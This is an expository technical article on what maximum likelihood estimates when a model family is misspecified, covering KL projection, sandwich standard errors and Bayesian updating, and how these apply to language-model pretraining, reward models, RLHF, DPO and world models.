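# What Misspecified Maximum Likelihood Optimizes in Alignment Training

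## What does maximum likelihood estimate when every available model is wrong?

Maximum likelihood estimation is the standard way of fitting a statistical model to data. The modeler chooses a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of adjustable numbers called parameters, then picks the setting that gives the observed data the highest probability. R. A. Fisher popularized the method in the 1920s, and most training of today's AI systems uses it. A language model learns to predict text by maximum likelihood. Developers use the method again to align the model, which means trying to make it behave as people want. They fit it to examples of good answers, and often fit a second model to human judgments about which of two answers is better.

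The classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume that the model family contains the distribution that produced the data. Statisticians call such a family well-specified, or realizable. A misspecified family does not contain that distribution, so it has no true parameter value to estimate. As the amount of data grows, the estimate still converges, but to the member of the family closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. KL divergence penalizes some errors hardly at all and others infinitely. A training stage whose model cannot fit its data applies these same penalties, whether or not they match what its developers care about.

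### From likelihood to KL divergence

Suppose the observations x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a distribution p. Nobody knows p, which stands for whatever process filled the dataset, collection habits included. The family offers a candidate q_θ for every parameter value θ. The likelihood of θ is the product of the probabilities (densities, for continuous data) that q_θ gives to the observations. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average log-likelihood:

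L(θ) = (1/n) [log q_θ(x₁) + … + log q_θ(xₙ)]

The same θ maximizes both. Machine-learning engineers usually flip the sign and minimize, and they call the flipped quantity the cross-entropy loss.

The KL divergence from p to a candidate q is

KL(p||q) = E_p[log(p(X)/q(X))]

where E_p means the average over values X that come from p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same variance it equals the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, as Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, works out. Two bell curves of variance 1 with means 1 apart therefore have a divergence of 0.5, and with means 6 apart a divergence of 18. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) Swapping the two distributions makes no difference in that special case. In general it makes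 a large one.

Now fix a θ and let n grow. By the law of large numbers L(θ) approaches E_p[log q_θ(X)]. Adding and subtracting log p(X) inside the average gives

E_p[log q_θ(X)] = E_p[log p(X)] − E_p[log(p(X)/q_θ(X))] = constant − KL(p||q_θ)

The constant does not depend on θ, so the same θ maximizes the expected log-likelihood and minimizes the KL divergence from the data. This holds whether or not p belongs to the family.

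The constant is minus the entropy of the data, and that entropy is the part of the loss that no model could remove. Nobody knows its value for something like human text, so a loss of 2.57 nats might come from a perfect model of noisy data or a bad model of predictable data.

The maximum likelihood estimate converges in probability to the θ that minimizes KL(p||q_θ) if the observations are independent draws from the same p, the minimizer is unique, and L(θ) converges to its limit uniformly over θ. The law of large numbers alone guarantees convergence only at each θ separately, which is not enough to ensure that the maximizer converges. The regularity conditions used to get uniform convergence are typically that θ ranges over a closed and bounded region, log q_θ(x) is continuous in θ, and |log q_θ(x)| is bounded for all θ by a single function of x with a finite average under p.

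Econometricians call that lowest point the pseudo-true parameter, and the corresponding distribution is the KL projection of p onto the family. Hansen's lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) also give the name quasi-maximum likelihood to the same procedure when the analyst admits that the family is only an approximation.

Neural networks don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The best-fitting parameters are not unique, because renumbering the hidden units changes the parameters but not the outputs. This is harmless as long as all the minimizing parameters describe the same distribution. If two different distributions tie for the best fit, the estimate can land on either, depending on the sample. Independence is also doubtful for text, since web pages copy one another, but White's later monograph, which Cosma Shalizi reviews, extends the theory to some dependent and heterogeneous data.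 In practice, the most clearly violated condition is that the maximum is actually found. The theorem describes the best fit in the family, but a training run that stops early or gets stuck may end elsewhere.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Berk and Huber with first asking, independently, whether the estimate converges when the model is wrong. Berk took a Bayesian approach and mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation only in passing. In 1967, Peter Huber gave very general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit. Hirotugu Akaike made KL divergence central in 1973 because he wanted a rule for how many terms to include in a regression or time-series model. De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary that takes its title from Akaike's paper,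 retraces the argument that maximizing likelihood approximately minimizes the divergence. Akaike still assumed that the largest of his nested models contained the truth. White dropped that assumption and added tests for misspecification and standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong.

White also warns in the abstract that the limit exists but may or may not be the right value for the particular quantity someone cares about. A misspecified fit can be exactly right about one feature of the data and useless for another. If you fit an exponential distribution to any positive data, the estimated rate is one over the sample average, so the fitted mean is right even if the shape is badly off. If you fit a straight line with normal errors to a curved relationship, maximum likelihood gives the ordinary least-squares line, which is still the best linear predictor.

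### Two peaks, one bell curve

For example, suppose half the data come from a normal distribution with mean −3 and variance 1, and the other half from one with mean 3 and variance 1. The model family consists of all normal distributions, with any mean m and variance v. None of them has two peaks, as the data distribution does, so the family is misspecified.

The expected loss of a candidate is

½ log(2πv) + E_p[(X − m)²]/(2v)

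For any v, the second term is smallest when m is the mean of the data, which is 0. The expression then becomes ½ log(2πv) + V/(2v), where V is the variance of the data, and setting its derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = V. V is the variance within each peak, which is 1, plus the squared distance from each peak to the center, which is 9. So the KL projection is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10.

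At 0, the fitted density is 0.126, about 28 times the true density of 0.0044. At the peaks, the fitted density is only 0.080, while the true density is 0.199. More data will not correct these errors, because this is the fit in the limit of infinite data. The fitted mean and variance are exactly correct, so the fit works for someone who needs only those. But a quarter of the samples drawn from it fall between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the data lie. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh make the same criticism of matching the mean of a two-peaked distribution, which centers the approximation on implausible values.

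Maximum likelihood tolerates probability on outcomes that never occur because the forward KL divergence it minimizes, KL(data||model), averages over the data. If a model is perfect except that it puts a tenth of its probability on such outcomes, every real outcome gets 0.9 of its proper probability, and the divergence is log(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats. If a model instead gives probability zero to something that happens once in a million draws, the divergence is infinite. Because forward KL penalizes omissions so much more heavily, a single bell curve that has to cover two distant peaks must put a lot of probability between them.

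The reverse KL divergence, KL(model||target), averages over the model's own samples, which reverses the penalties. It is 0.105 nats for a model that ignores a tenth of the target and copies the rest in proportion, but infinite for a model that can produce anything the target rules out. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a normal distribution fitted this way usually settles on one peak and spreads only as far as that peak allows. In the example, its mean is very near 3 or −3 and its variance is very near 1. It misses half of the data, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

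| Fitted normal distribution | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Each fit is better under one measure and worse under the other. Machine-learning writers call the forward direction mean-seeking or mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking. Vieira's *Interactive KL Divergence Fitting* lets readers drag the peaks and see how both fits change.

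The available information usually determines which divergence can be used. Computing reverse KL requires evaluating the target, at least up to a constant factor, at points the model generates. A dataset provides only samples, so learning from one usually means using forward KL. Reverse KL is used when a function can score whatever the model produces.

### Where the training pipeline uses likelihood

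Developers train a language model in stages. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the project's environmental impact, identifies the preference-tuning method as direct preference optimization (DPO). Other developers train a separate reward model instead. Systems that plan or act in a physical or simulated environment may also have a world model, which predicts what follows an action.

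| Stage | Does it maximize a likelihood? | Of what data | Over what family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Each next token in a large text corpus, given the text before it | Next-token distributions the network can produce |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Yes | A demonstrator's responses or actions, given the prompt or situation | Policies the network can produce |
| Reward model | Yes | Which of two responses a judge preferred | Choice probabilities that follow from one score per response |
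| Reinforcement learning | No | None; the model generates its own responses and a reward function scores them | Policies the network can produce |
| DPO | Yes | Which of two responses a judge preferred | Choice probabilities that follow from a policy's own probabilities |
| World model | Usually | Recorded next states or observations, given the current one and an action | Transition distributions the network can produce |

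A token is a word or a piece of one. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response or action in each situation.

Pretraining is plain maximum likelihood estimation. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the sum over positions of log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the corpus. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the KL divergence for whole documents is also a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over the prefixes in the corpus. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same formula to different data, maximizing the likelihood of the response tokens given an instruction. Roboticists do the same with the actions of a human driver or operator and call it behavior cloning.

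A reward model needs an extra assumption, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. The Bradley-Terry model supplies it. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. In practice, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe, developers often take the language model itself, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in one that outputs a single number. They then minimize

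−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

over recorded comparisons, with y⁺ the winner and y⁻ the loser. What this likelihood describes is the choice. The responses themselves are given, and the model makes no attempt to say how probable they are.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the KL argument also applies to the Bradley-Terry loss. Up to constants, this loss is the KL divergence between the actual probability that y beats y′ and the probability implied by their scores, averaged over the pairs in the data. If judges pick A over B 70% of the time, scoring A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, makes that pair's divergence zero. When no set of scores can make the divergence zero for every pair, the fit trades off errors between pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears.

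Reinforcement learning has no such dataset to match. In its usual form for preference training, the policy π maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π||π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from the stage before, and β sets the price of moving away from it. If π could be any policy at all, the best one would be

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the reference finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the better one becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 times. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective leaves, for each prompt,

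β log Z(x) − β KL(π||π_r)

The first term does not depend on π, so this kind of reinforcement learning is also a projection onto a family, but in the reverse direction and toward a target that the reward model defines. Swamy and colleagues prove this result for policy families in general. They describe two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as a forward KL projection from the comparisons onto reward models, followed by a reverse KL projection onto policies. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, draw the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

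DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gets rid of the separate reward model by reading the formula for π_r backwards. Any policy π is the best response to some reward, namely

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, and there the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. The remaining part, β times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss, whose derivation Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in full:

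−E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

The direct method trains a policy, and in statistical terms it is a classifier of comparisons whose scores come from that policy. Like a reward model, it is fitted to the judges' choices, but it can use only scores that some available policy can express. Swamy and colleagues show that the two-stage and direct methods end at the same policy if reward models and policies can express exactly the same scores and the optimization is exact. When the objective includes a reference policy, their proof also requires the optimal policies to lie inside the family of available policies, an assumption that fails under misspecification.

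*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, reports that work on reasoning and agents often skips the stage that learns from preferences and instead rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 skipped that stage because every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data allowed such a check. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this let them avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate training. Likelihood still affects the result in these pipelines. The book notes that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, and the attempts the model makes at the start depend on the earlier likelihood fits.

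The two-peak example applies almost unchanged to world models. These models are trained on recorded transitions, usually to maximize the likelihood of what happened next. When the outputs are continuous, engineers often minimize squared error, which is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the data under a normal distribution with fixed variance. If a ball rolls left half the time and right half the time, a model trained this way predicts that the ball will be in the middle.

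## What does statistical theory still guarantee for a wrong model?

Even when the model family is misspecified, statistical theory can still describe how far an estimate from finite data is likely to lie from the pseudo-true parameter θ*. However, the usual formula for the error bars no longer holds.

### Error bars around the pseudo-true parameter

Let s(x) be the score, meaning the gradient of log q_θ(x) with respect to θ, taken at θ*. Its average under the data distribution p is zero, because θ* maximizes the expected log-likelihood and the slope at a maximum is zero. Two matrices determine how the estimate behaves near θ*:

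J = −E_p[∇² log q_θ(X)] and V = E_p[s(X)s(X)ᵀ], both taken at θ*

J measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak. V measures how much the score varies from one observation to the next. At the estimate θ̂ the average score over the sample is zero, and a first-order Taylor expansion around θ* turns that fact into

θ̂ − θ* ≈ J⁻¹ × (average of s(x₁), …, s(xₙ))

By the central limit theorem the average on the right is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance V/n. So for large n

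θ̂ is approximately Normal(θ*, J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n)

The matrix J⁻¹VJ⁻¹ is the sandwich covariance. Geyer (2013) derives it in full in *5601 Notes* and explains the name, with V as the ham and the two copies of J⁻¹ as the bread.

When the family is well-specified, J and V are equal, and both go by the name Fisher information. The sandwich then collapses to J⁻¹, which most statistical software reports by default. To see why the equality breaks down, differentiate the logarithm twice, which gives ∇² log q = ∇²q/q − ssᵀ. Averaging under p and changing the sign yields

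J = V − E_p[∇²q_θ(X)/q_θ(X)]

If p equals q_θ, the densities inside the last average cancel. What remains is the integral of ∇²q_θ, and this is zero because q_θ integrates to one for every θ. If p is some other distribution, nothing cancels, and J and V generally differ. (White built a test for misspecification on the difference.)

In the earlier two-peak example, the best-fitting normal distribution had mean 0 and variance 10. For the variance parameter, J is 0.005 and V is 0.00095, so the usual formula gives the estimate a variance of 200/n, while the sandwich formula gives 38/n. With 1,000 observations, the usual standard error is 0.45 and the correct one is 0.19. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty here because a normal distribution produces more extreme values than these data contain. For the mean parameter, both formulas give 10/n.

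In other data, the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small, sometimes for one coefficient but not for another in the same regression. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) ran a linear regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one for the percentage of industrial buildings, which cut that coefficient's t-statistic from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, it was only 0.58 times the usual one. The bootstrap, which refits the regression to tracts resampled at random, gave standard errors within about 6% of the sandwich ones for every coefficient. Buja and colleagues show that, in theory, the usual and sandwich standard errors can differ by any factor in either direction.

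The sandwich is a large-sample result and can be unreliable in small samples. In one of Geyer's examples with 20 observations, the 95% interval for a scale parameter runs from −0.03 to 1.96, even though the parameter cannot be negative. Buja and colleagues add that the sandwich estimate is less efficient than the usual one when the model is right, and that it is sensitive to outliers. The formula also requires J to have an inverse, which it often lacks for neural networks. For example, doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in that direction.

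### When the mean is still right

Distributions other than the exponential can also give the right mean when their shape is wrong. In 1984 Gouriéroux, Monfort and Trognon found exactly which families do. They studied regressions, where the model gives the mean of an outcome y as a function m(x, θ) of inputs x, and asked when maximum likelihood recovers the right θ even though the rest of the assumed distribution is wrong.

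The families that work are the linear exponential families, whose densities have the form

q_m(y) = exp(A(m) + B(y) + C(m)y)

where m is the mean. The Poisson and Bernoulli families belong here, and so do the exponential family and the normal family with a fixed variance. The proof that they work is short. Suppose the true mean at some input is m₀. The expected log-likelihood of a candidate m is then A(m) + C(m)m₀ plus the average of B(y), and this last term does not depend on m. So the choice of m depends on the data distribution only through m₀. Now imagine replacing the data with draws from the family's own member that has mean m₀. The comparison between candidates is unchanged, and for those draws the KL argument gives m₀ as the best choice. It must therefore be the best choice for the real data too. If one θ gives the correct mean at every input, that θ maximizes the expected log-likelihood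 at every input at once.

Other families lack this protection. The Laplace distribution, a common alternative to the normal, is symmetric with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Fitting its center by maximum likelihood minimizes the absolute error, so it estimates the median. If the data are waiting times from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the fitted center converges to the median, 0.69. *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault, 2017) surveys how which families are safe depends on the assumptions about the noise. For example, if the noise is symmetric around zero at every input, the median equals the mean, so the Laplace fit also recovers the mean.

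Count data are a standard application. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts usually vary more. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984) showed in a companion paper, *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, that the coefficients of Poisson models with specification errors can still converge to the right values without any assumption about the distribution of the disturbances.

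Getting the variance wrong does make the estimates less precise. Gouriéroux and colleagues derived a lower bound on the covariance of these estimators and showed that an analyst can reach it with consistent estimates of the parameters that govern the variance. Young and Shah (2024), in *Sandwich regression for accurate and robust estimation*, treat the same problem in grouped and repeated measurements, where a wrong model of how observations vary together makes the estimates inefficient. Their method searches a class of estimators for the one with the smallest variance, instead of relying on such a model to be correct.

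The theorem's usefulness for an AI training stage depends on the kind of output. It helps with a world model trained on squared error, which learns the average next state whatever the shape of the noise, provided the network can represent that average. (For the ball that rolls left or right, the average is correct but a poor forecast.) The theorem adds nothing for a yes-or-no outcome, because the mean is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution. A reward model fitted to choices between two responses therefore has no other part of the distribution that it could safely get wrong, and neither does a model trained on next-token prediction.

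### Where the inputs fall

Suppose y equals x² exactly, with no noise, and an analyst fits a straight line. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1 and intercept −1/6. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the best line has slope 0 and intercept 1/3. In general, if x is uniform between a and b, the slope is a + b. The model and the relationship between x and y are the same in both cases, so the best line changes only because the distribution of x does.

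Textbooks usually treat the inputs of a regression as fixed numbers. They have a good reason to when the model is correct: it describes y given x, so the distribution of x cancels out of every likelihood ratio and carries no information about θ. Buja and colleagues prove that for linear regression this argument holds only when the true mean function is linear. Among populations that share the same mean function, the best line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that function is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls ignoring the distribution of the inputs "perilous under misspecification".

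Two studies of the same relationship can thus report different slopes and both be right about their own population. Buja and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement researchers find when they pool studies. They also point out that a narrow range of inputs makes a wrong model look correct, since almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. An analyst can see on a plot that two studies cover different ranges of a single input, but when there are many inputs, the studies can differ in which combinations they cover, and separate summaries of each input do not reveal this.

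Random inputs add sampling error too. Suppose we draw 100 random values of x between 0 and 1, compute y = x² without noise, and fit a line. The slope varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.032, only because each sample contains different points on the curve. The usual formula, which treats the curvature as random noise, gives 0.026, while the sandwich formula gives the correct 0.032.

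Changing how often each input occurs is equivalent to reweighting the data. With a weight w(x) on each input, maximum likelihood minimizes

E[w(X) KL(p(·|X) || q_θ(·|X))]

where p(·|x) is the true distribution of outcomes at input x and q_θ(·|x) is the model's. If the family is realizable, some θ makes the divergence zero at every input. The weighted average is then zero as well, whatever the weights, and no other θ can do better. Reweighting changes only how quickly the estimate converges. If the truth were y = 2x + 1, every weighting would return a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1.

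If the family is misspecified, no θ makes all the divergences zero. Reducing the error at some inputs increases it at others, so the best θ depends on how heavily each input is weighted. In the example with x between −1 and 1, counting each positive x nine times as heavily as each negative one moves the best slope from 0 to 0.38. In alignment training, people set these sampling weights through choices such as which prompts to include or which pairs of responses to send to judges, often without thinking of those choices as part of the objective.

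In a well-specified family, reweighting is harmless if the weights depend only on x and leave enough variation in the inputs to identify θ. A slope, for example, cannot be identified if x is always 1. If an analyst discards observations because of their outcome, the distribution of y given x changes, and the estimate changes even though the family is well specified. Filtering training examples by response quality also makes the weights depend on y.

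Econometricians have the same problem with the generalized method of moments, which chooses parameters to bring several averages as close to zero as possible, using a matrix to weight them. As the lecture notes *Model Selection* explain, the matrix affects only the precision of the estimate if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the matrix changes what the method estimates, so the popular practice of updating the matrix and refitting estimates something different each round.

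### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian analyst multiplies a prior distribution over parameters by the likelihood and rescales the result to get a posterior distribution. With enough data, the log of the posterior odds between two parameter values grows roughly as n times the difference between their KL divergences from the data, so the posterior should concentrate at the pseudo-true parameter θ*. Jewson (2026) recounts in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that R. H. Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966, and that Kleijn and van der Vaart later showed that the posterior is also approximately normal around θ* under regularity conditions.

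The posterior's variance is J⁻¹/n rather than the sandwich variance, so a 95% Bayesian interval may contain θ* in more or fewer than 95% of repeated samples. The Bayesian interval for the variance of the two-peak data is more than twice as wide as it should be.

One common repair raises the likelihood to a power η before multiplying it by the prior. Statisticians call η the learning rate, though it has nothing to do with the step size of the same name in neural network training. At η = 1 the rule is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the analyst learns nothing from the data. The resulting posterior,

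prior(θ) × exp(η × log-likelihood(θ)) / constant

has the same form as the best policy in KL-regularized reinforcement learning, with the prior as the reference policy, the log-likelihood as the reward and η as 1/β. Jewson notes that a single η cannot in general give every parameter the right spread. The two-peak example confirms it: the mean needs η = 1 and the variance needs η of about 5.3.

A posterior can also put nearly all its probability on one hypothesis for no good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider an analyst who allows only two possibilities for a coin, a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. The coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. But over 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by 100 or more about a third of the time, and a difference of 100 gives one possibility odds of 2²⁰⁰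 to 1 over the other.

Their main experiment is a linear regression in which the family's best member is unique and good. On each draw they tossed a fair coin. On tails they generated independent normal inputs and an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads they recorded a point with every input and the outcome equal to zero. The analyst considers models with 0 to 50 inputs and makes only one error, which is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The family still contains the true mean function, and its best member, the KL projection, uses the correct four inputs with the correct coefficients.

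Standard Bayesian averaging over the models still did badly. The posterior favored models with far too many inputs, and until about 100 observations the squared prediction error was about three times the best achievable. Bayesian averaging eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. This suggests that it would never recover with no limit on the number of inputs, though they did not prove this for this model. In the control experiment, with the same noise everywhere, standard Bayes did very well and the extra inputs did no harm.

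The failure comes from averaging. At the all-zero points, every model with a small intercept predicts a value near zero. Elsewhere, the predictions of models with many inputs differ. Averaging the models therefore gives a predictive distribution that is narrow at the all-zero points and wide elsewhere, like the data, and no single model in the family has that shape. The average can assign higher probability to the next observation than even the KL projection does, so standard Bayes favors it, even though its mean prediction follows the noise. Any single model in this family with low log loss also has low squared error, but a mixture of them may not.

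Lowering the learning rate η fixes the problem in these experiments. SafeBayes chooses η by going through the data in order and scoring how well a single model drawn at random from the posterior would predict each next observation. It picks the η with the best total score, so accuracy that comes only from averaging the posterior's models does not count. In a variant of the experiment with polynomial curves, it chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes then predicted far better than standard Bayes under misspecification and only slightly worse when the model was correct. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion did not help. Cross-validation worked with squared error but failed with log loss.

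Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they designed the data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. The effects shrank when the easy points varied a little instead of sitting exactly at zero. One widely used prior avoided the failure until they raised the share of easy points. Still, the experiment shows that Bayesian updating does not always find the KL projection as quickly as one would expect with a correct model. This result is consistent with the known theorems, which require stronger conditions for a wrong model than for a right one.

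### Is the pseudo-true parameter worth estimating?

The statistician David Freedman (2009) questioned the usefulness of much of this theory in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. He argues that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, so the sandwich estimator adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may get the variance right, but the parameters are likely to be meaningless "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". Because the method ignores bias, he argues, a researcher can end up with a reliable margin of error around an estimate that is irrelevant to their question.

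For example, when the best-fitting line through y = x² is flat, an analyst with enough data can report a slope of zero with a tiny, valid standard error. A reader would conclude that x is unrelated to y, even though x completely determines y.

Buja and colleagues treat the slope as a property of the population, like an average or a correlation, which exists whether or not any model is true, rather than as a parameter of the process that generated the data. They suggest interpreting it as a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations, with each pair weighted by the squared distance between its x values. This average exactly equals the least-squares slope. For y = x², the slope between two points is the sum of their x values, so between −1 and 1 the positive and negative slopes cancel and the average is zero. Zero correctly summarizes the average trend, but it would mislead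 anyone who wanted to know the effect of changing x at a particular value.

Statisticians have not settled how to interpret the parameters of a misspecified model. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification (2014)* notes that the meaning of the coefficients is "rather unclear" when the true relationship is nonlinear, and aims to provide one. Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, still lists the interpretation of parameters among the things he wants to understand better.

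The defense is stronger for prediction. The least-squares line remains the best linear predictor, and Grünwald and van Ommen add that its fitted variance equals the average squared error of its future predictions, so the variance correctly measures the model's accuracy even when the line is wrong. The projection therefore has a legitimate use in making predictions with low squared error on inputs like those in the data. Grünwald and van Ommen call such uses the tasks associated with KL divergence, and these tasks can differ between model families.

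Freedman's objection matters most when researchers interpret coefficients as causes or mechanisms. Developers of AI systems rarely interpret individual weights and mostly care about predictions and scores, so they can rely on the predictive defense as long as the distribution of inputs stays the same. The line fitted between 0 and 1, for example, has an average squared error of 1/180 over that range, but its squared error at x = −1 is 845 times as large.

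## Can a very large neural network be misspecified?

A neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters can be misspecified, even though a large enough network can approximate almost any continuous function of its inputs. Such a network can fail to match what its developers want for at least four reasons, and adding parameters reliably helps with only one.

| Source of misspecification | Example | Does a larger network remove it? |
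|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Too few parameters to fit every pattern in the text | Yes, gradually |
| Structural constraint | One score per response; a fixed context window | Only if the constraint loosens as the network grows |
| Missing information | The data depend on something absent from the input | No |
| Wrong assumption about labels | Near-even votes read as near-equal quality | No |

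### Capacity and structure

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how closely the openly documented Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, approach the best possible fit to their training text. A network that could represent any function would reach its lowest training loss by predicting, for each context, the frequencies with which tokens followed it in the corpus. Izzo compared the models' predictions with these frequencies on about 84,000 contexts, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the contexts, and agreement generally improved with model size. But a long tail of contexts had large distances, some close to 1.

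Much of that tail is harmless. A context that occurs once has only one recorded continuation, and a model that gave that continuation probability one would be memorizing the corpus. Contexts that occur at least 10,000 times are more revealing. Among these, the 12-billion-parameter model did worst where the next token was most uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between uncertainty and distance. For example, the start of a line of code that declares a private string, which many different names can follow, occurs 14,151 times, yet the distance is still 0.79. The results don't show how much of this error remains in today's leading models, which are far larger.

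A structural constraint limits the model family however many parameters the network has. For example, a reward model that gives each response one score cannot represent circular preferences. A context window similarly limits a language model. As *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes, a standard model with a window of N tokens conditions on at most N tokens, so its predictions cannot depend directly on text before that window.

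Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example small enough to compute exactly. The data are sequences of three tokens in which the first and last always match. Each model in the family predicts a token from only the one before it, so it can't use the first token to predict the third. The KL projection onto this family produces a matching sequence only 39% of the time. If the models could condition on the two previous tokens, the family would contain the data distribution.

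Developers choose some constraints. To save memory, they often freeze a network's weights during fine-tuning and learn only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Raising the rank loosens this constraint.

The final layer of a language model also has limited rank. It turns a hidden vector of D numbers into one score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. D is typically a few thousand, and V is often much larger. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) explains that the logits therefore lie in a space of dimension D, which limits the next-token distributions the model can produce. If D were 1, the tokens would lie along a line, and a token between two others could never be the most likely. With D = 2, the tokens can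 lie on a circle, and a long hidden vector pointing at any token makes that token nearly certain, but getting all the other probabilities right may take many more dimensions.

This constraint seems to matter most in small models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to degrade late in pretraining, and attributed this to the limited rank. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still says the limit partly restricts what models can express in practice. However, Izzo fitted logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, directly to the observed frequencies. These logits matched the frequencies much more closely than even the largest trained models did, so the output rank cannot explain most of the gap on those contexts. Whether this holds for the roughly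 300 billion predictions made in training is an open question.

### Missing inputs and misread labels

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the observations an agent receives, and the same distinction applies to training data. Suppose a doctor's prescriptions depend on a physical examination that the written record omits. If half of the patients with identical records need antibiotics, a network of any size trained on those records will prescribe antibiotics with probability one half. This probability is correct given the record, so the family may be well-specified in the strict sense. The prescriptions are still bad, and only adding the examination results to the input would improve them. Missing information can also make a family misspecified. For instance, if two groups of judges each follow a Bradley-Terry model with different scores,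 their pooled choices generally do not follow any Bradley-Terry model.

Labels can also mean something other than what the model assumes. A Bradley-Terry model interprets a near-even vote as a sign that two responses are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the judges may simply have missed an important difference, such as a subtle factual error. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

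η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a judge would find after careful thought, β is the attention the judge pays and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If Δ is 2 and η is zero, judges pick the better response 88% of the time with β = 1 but only 55% with β = 0.1. Bradley-Terry then estimates a difference of 0.2.

More labels of the same kind cannot fix this, because β and Δ affect the choices only through their product. Low attention also makes each label less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels.

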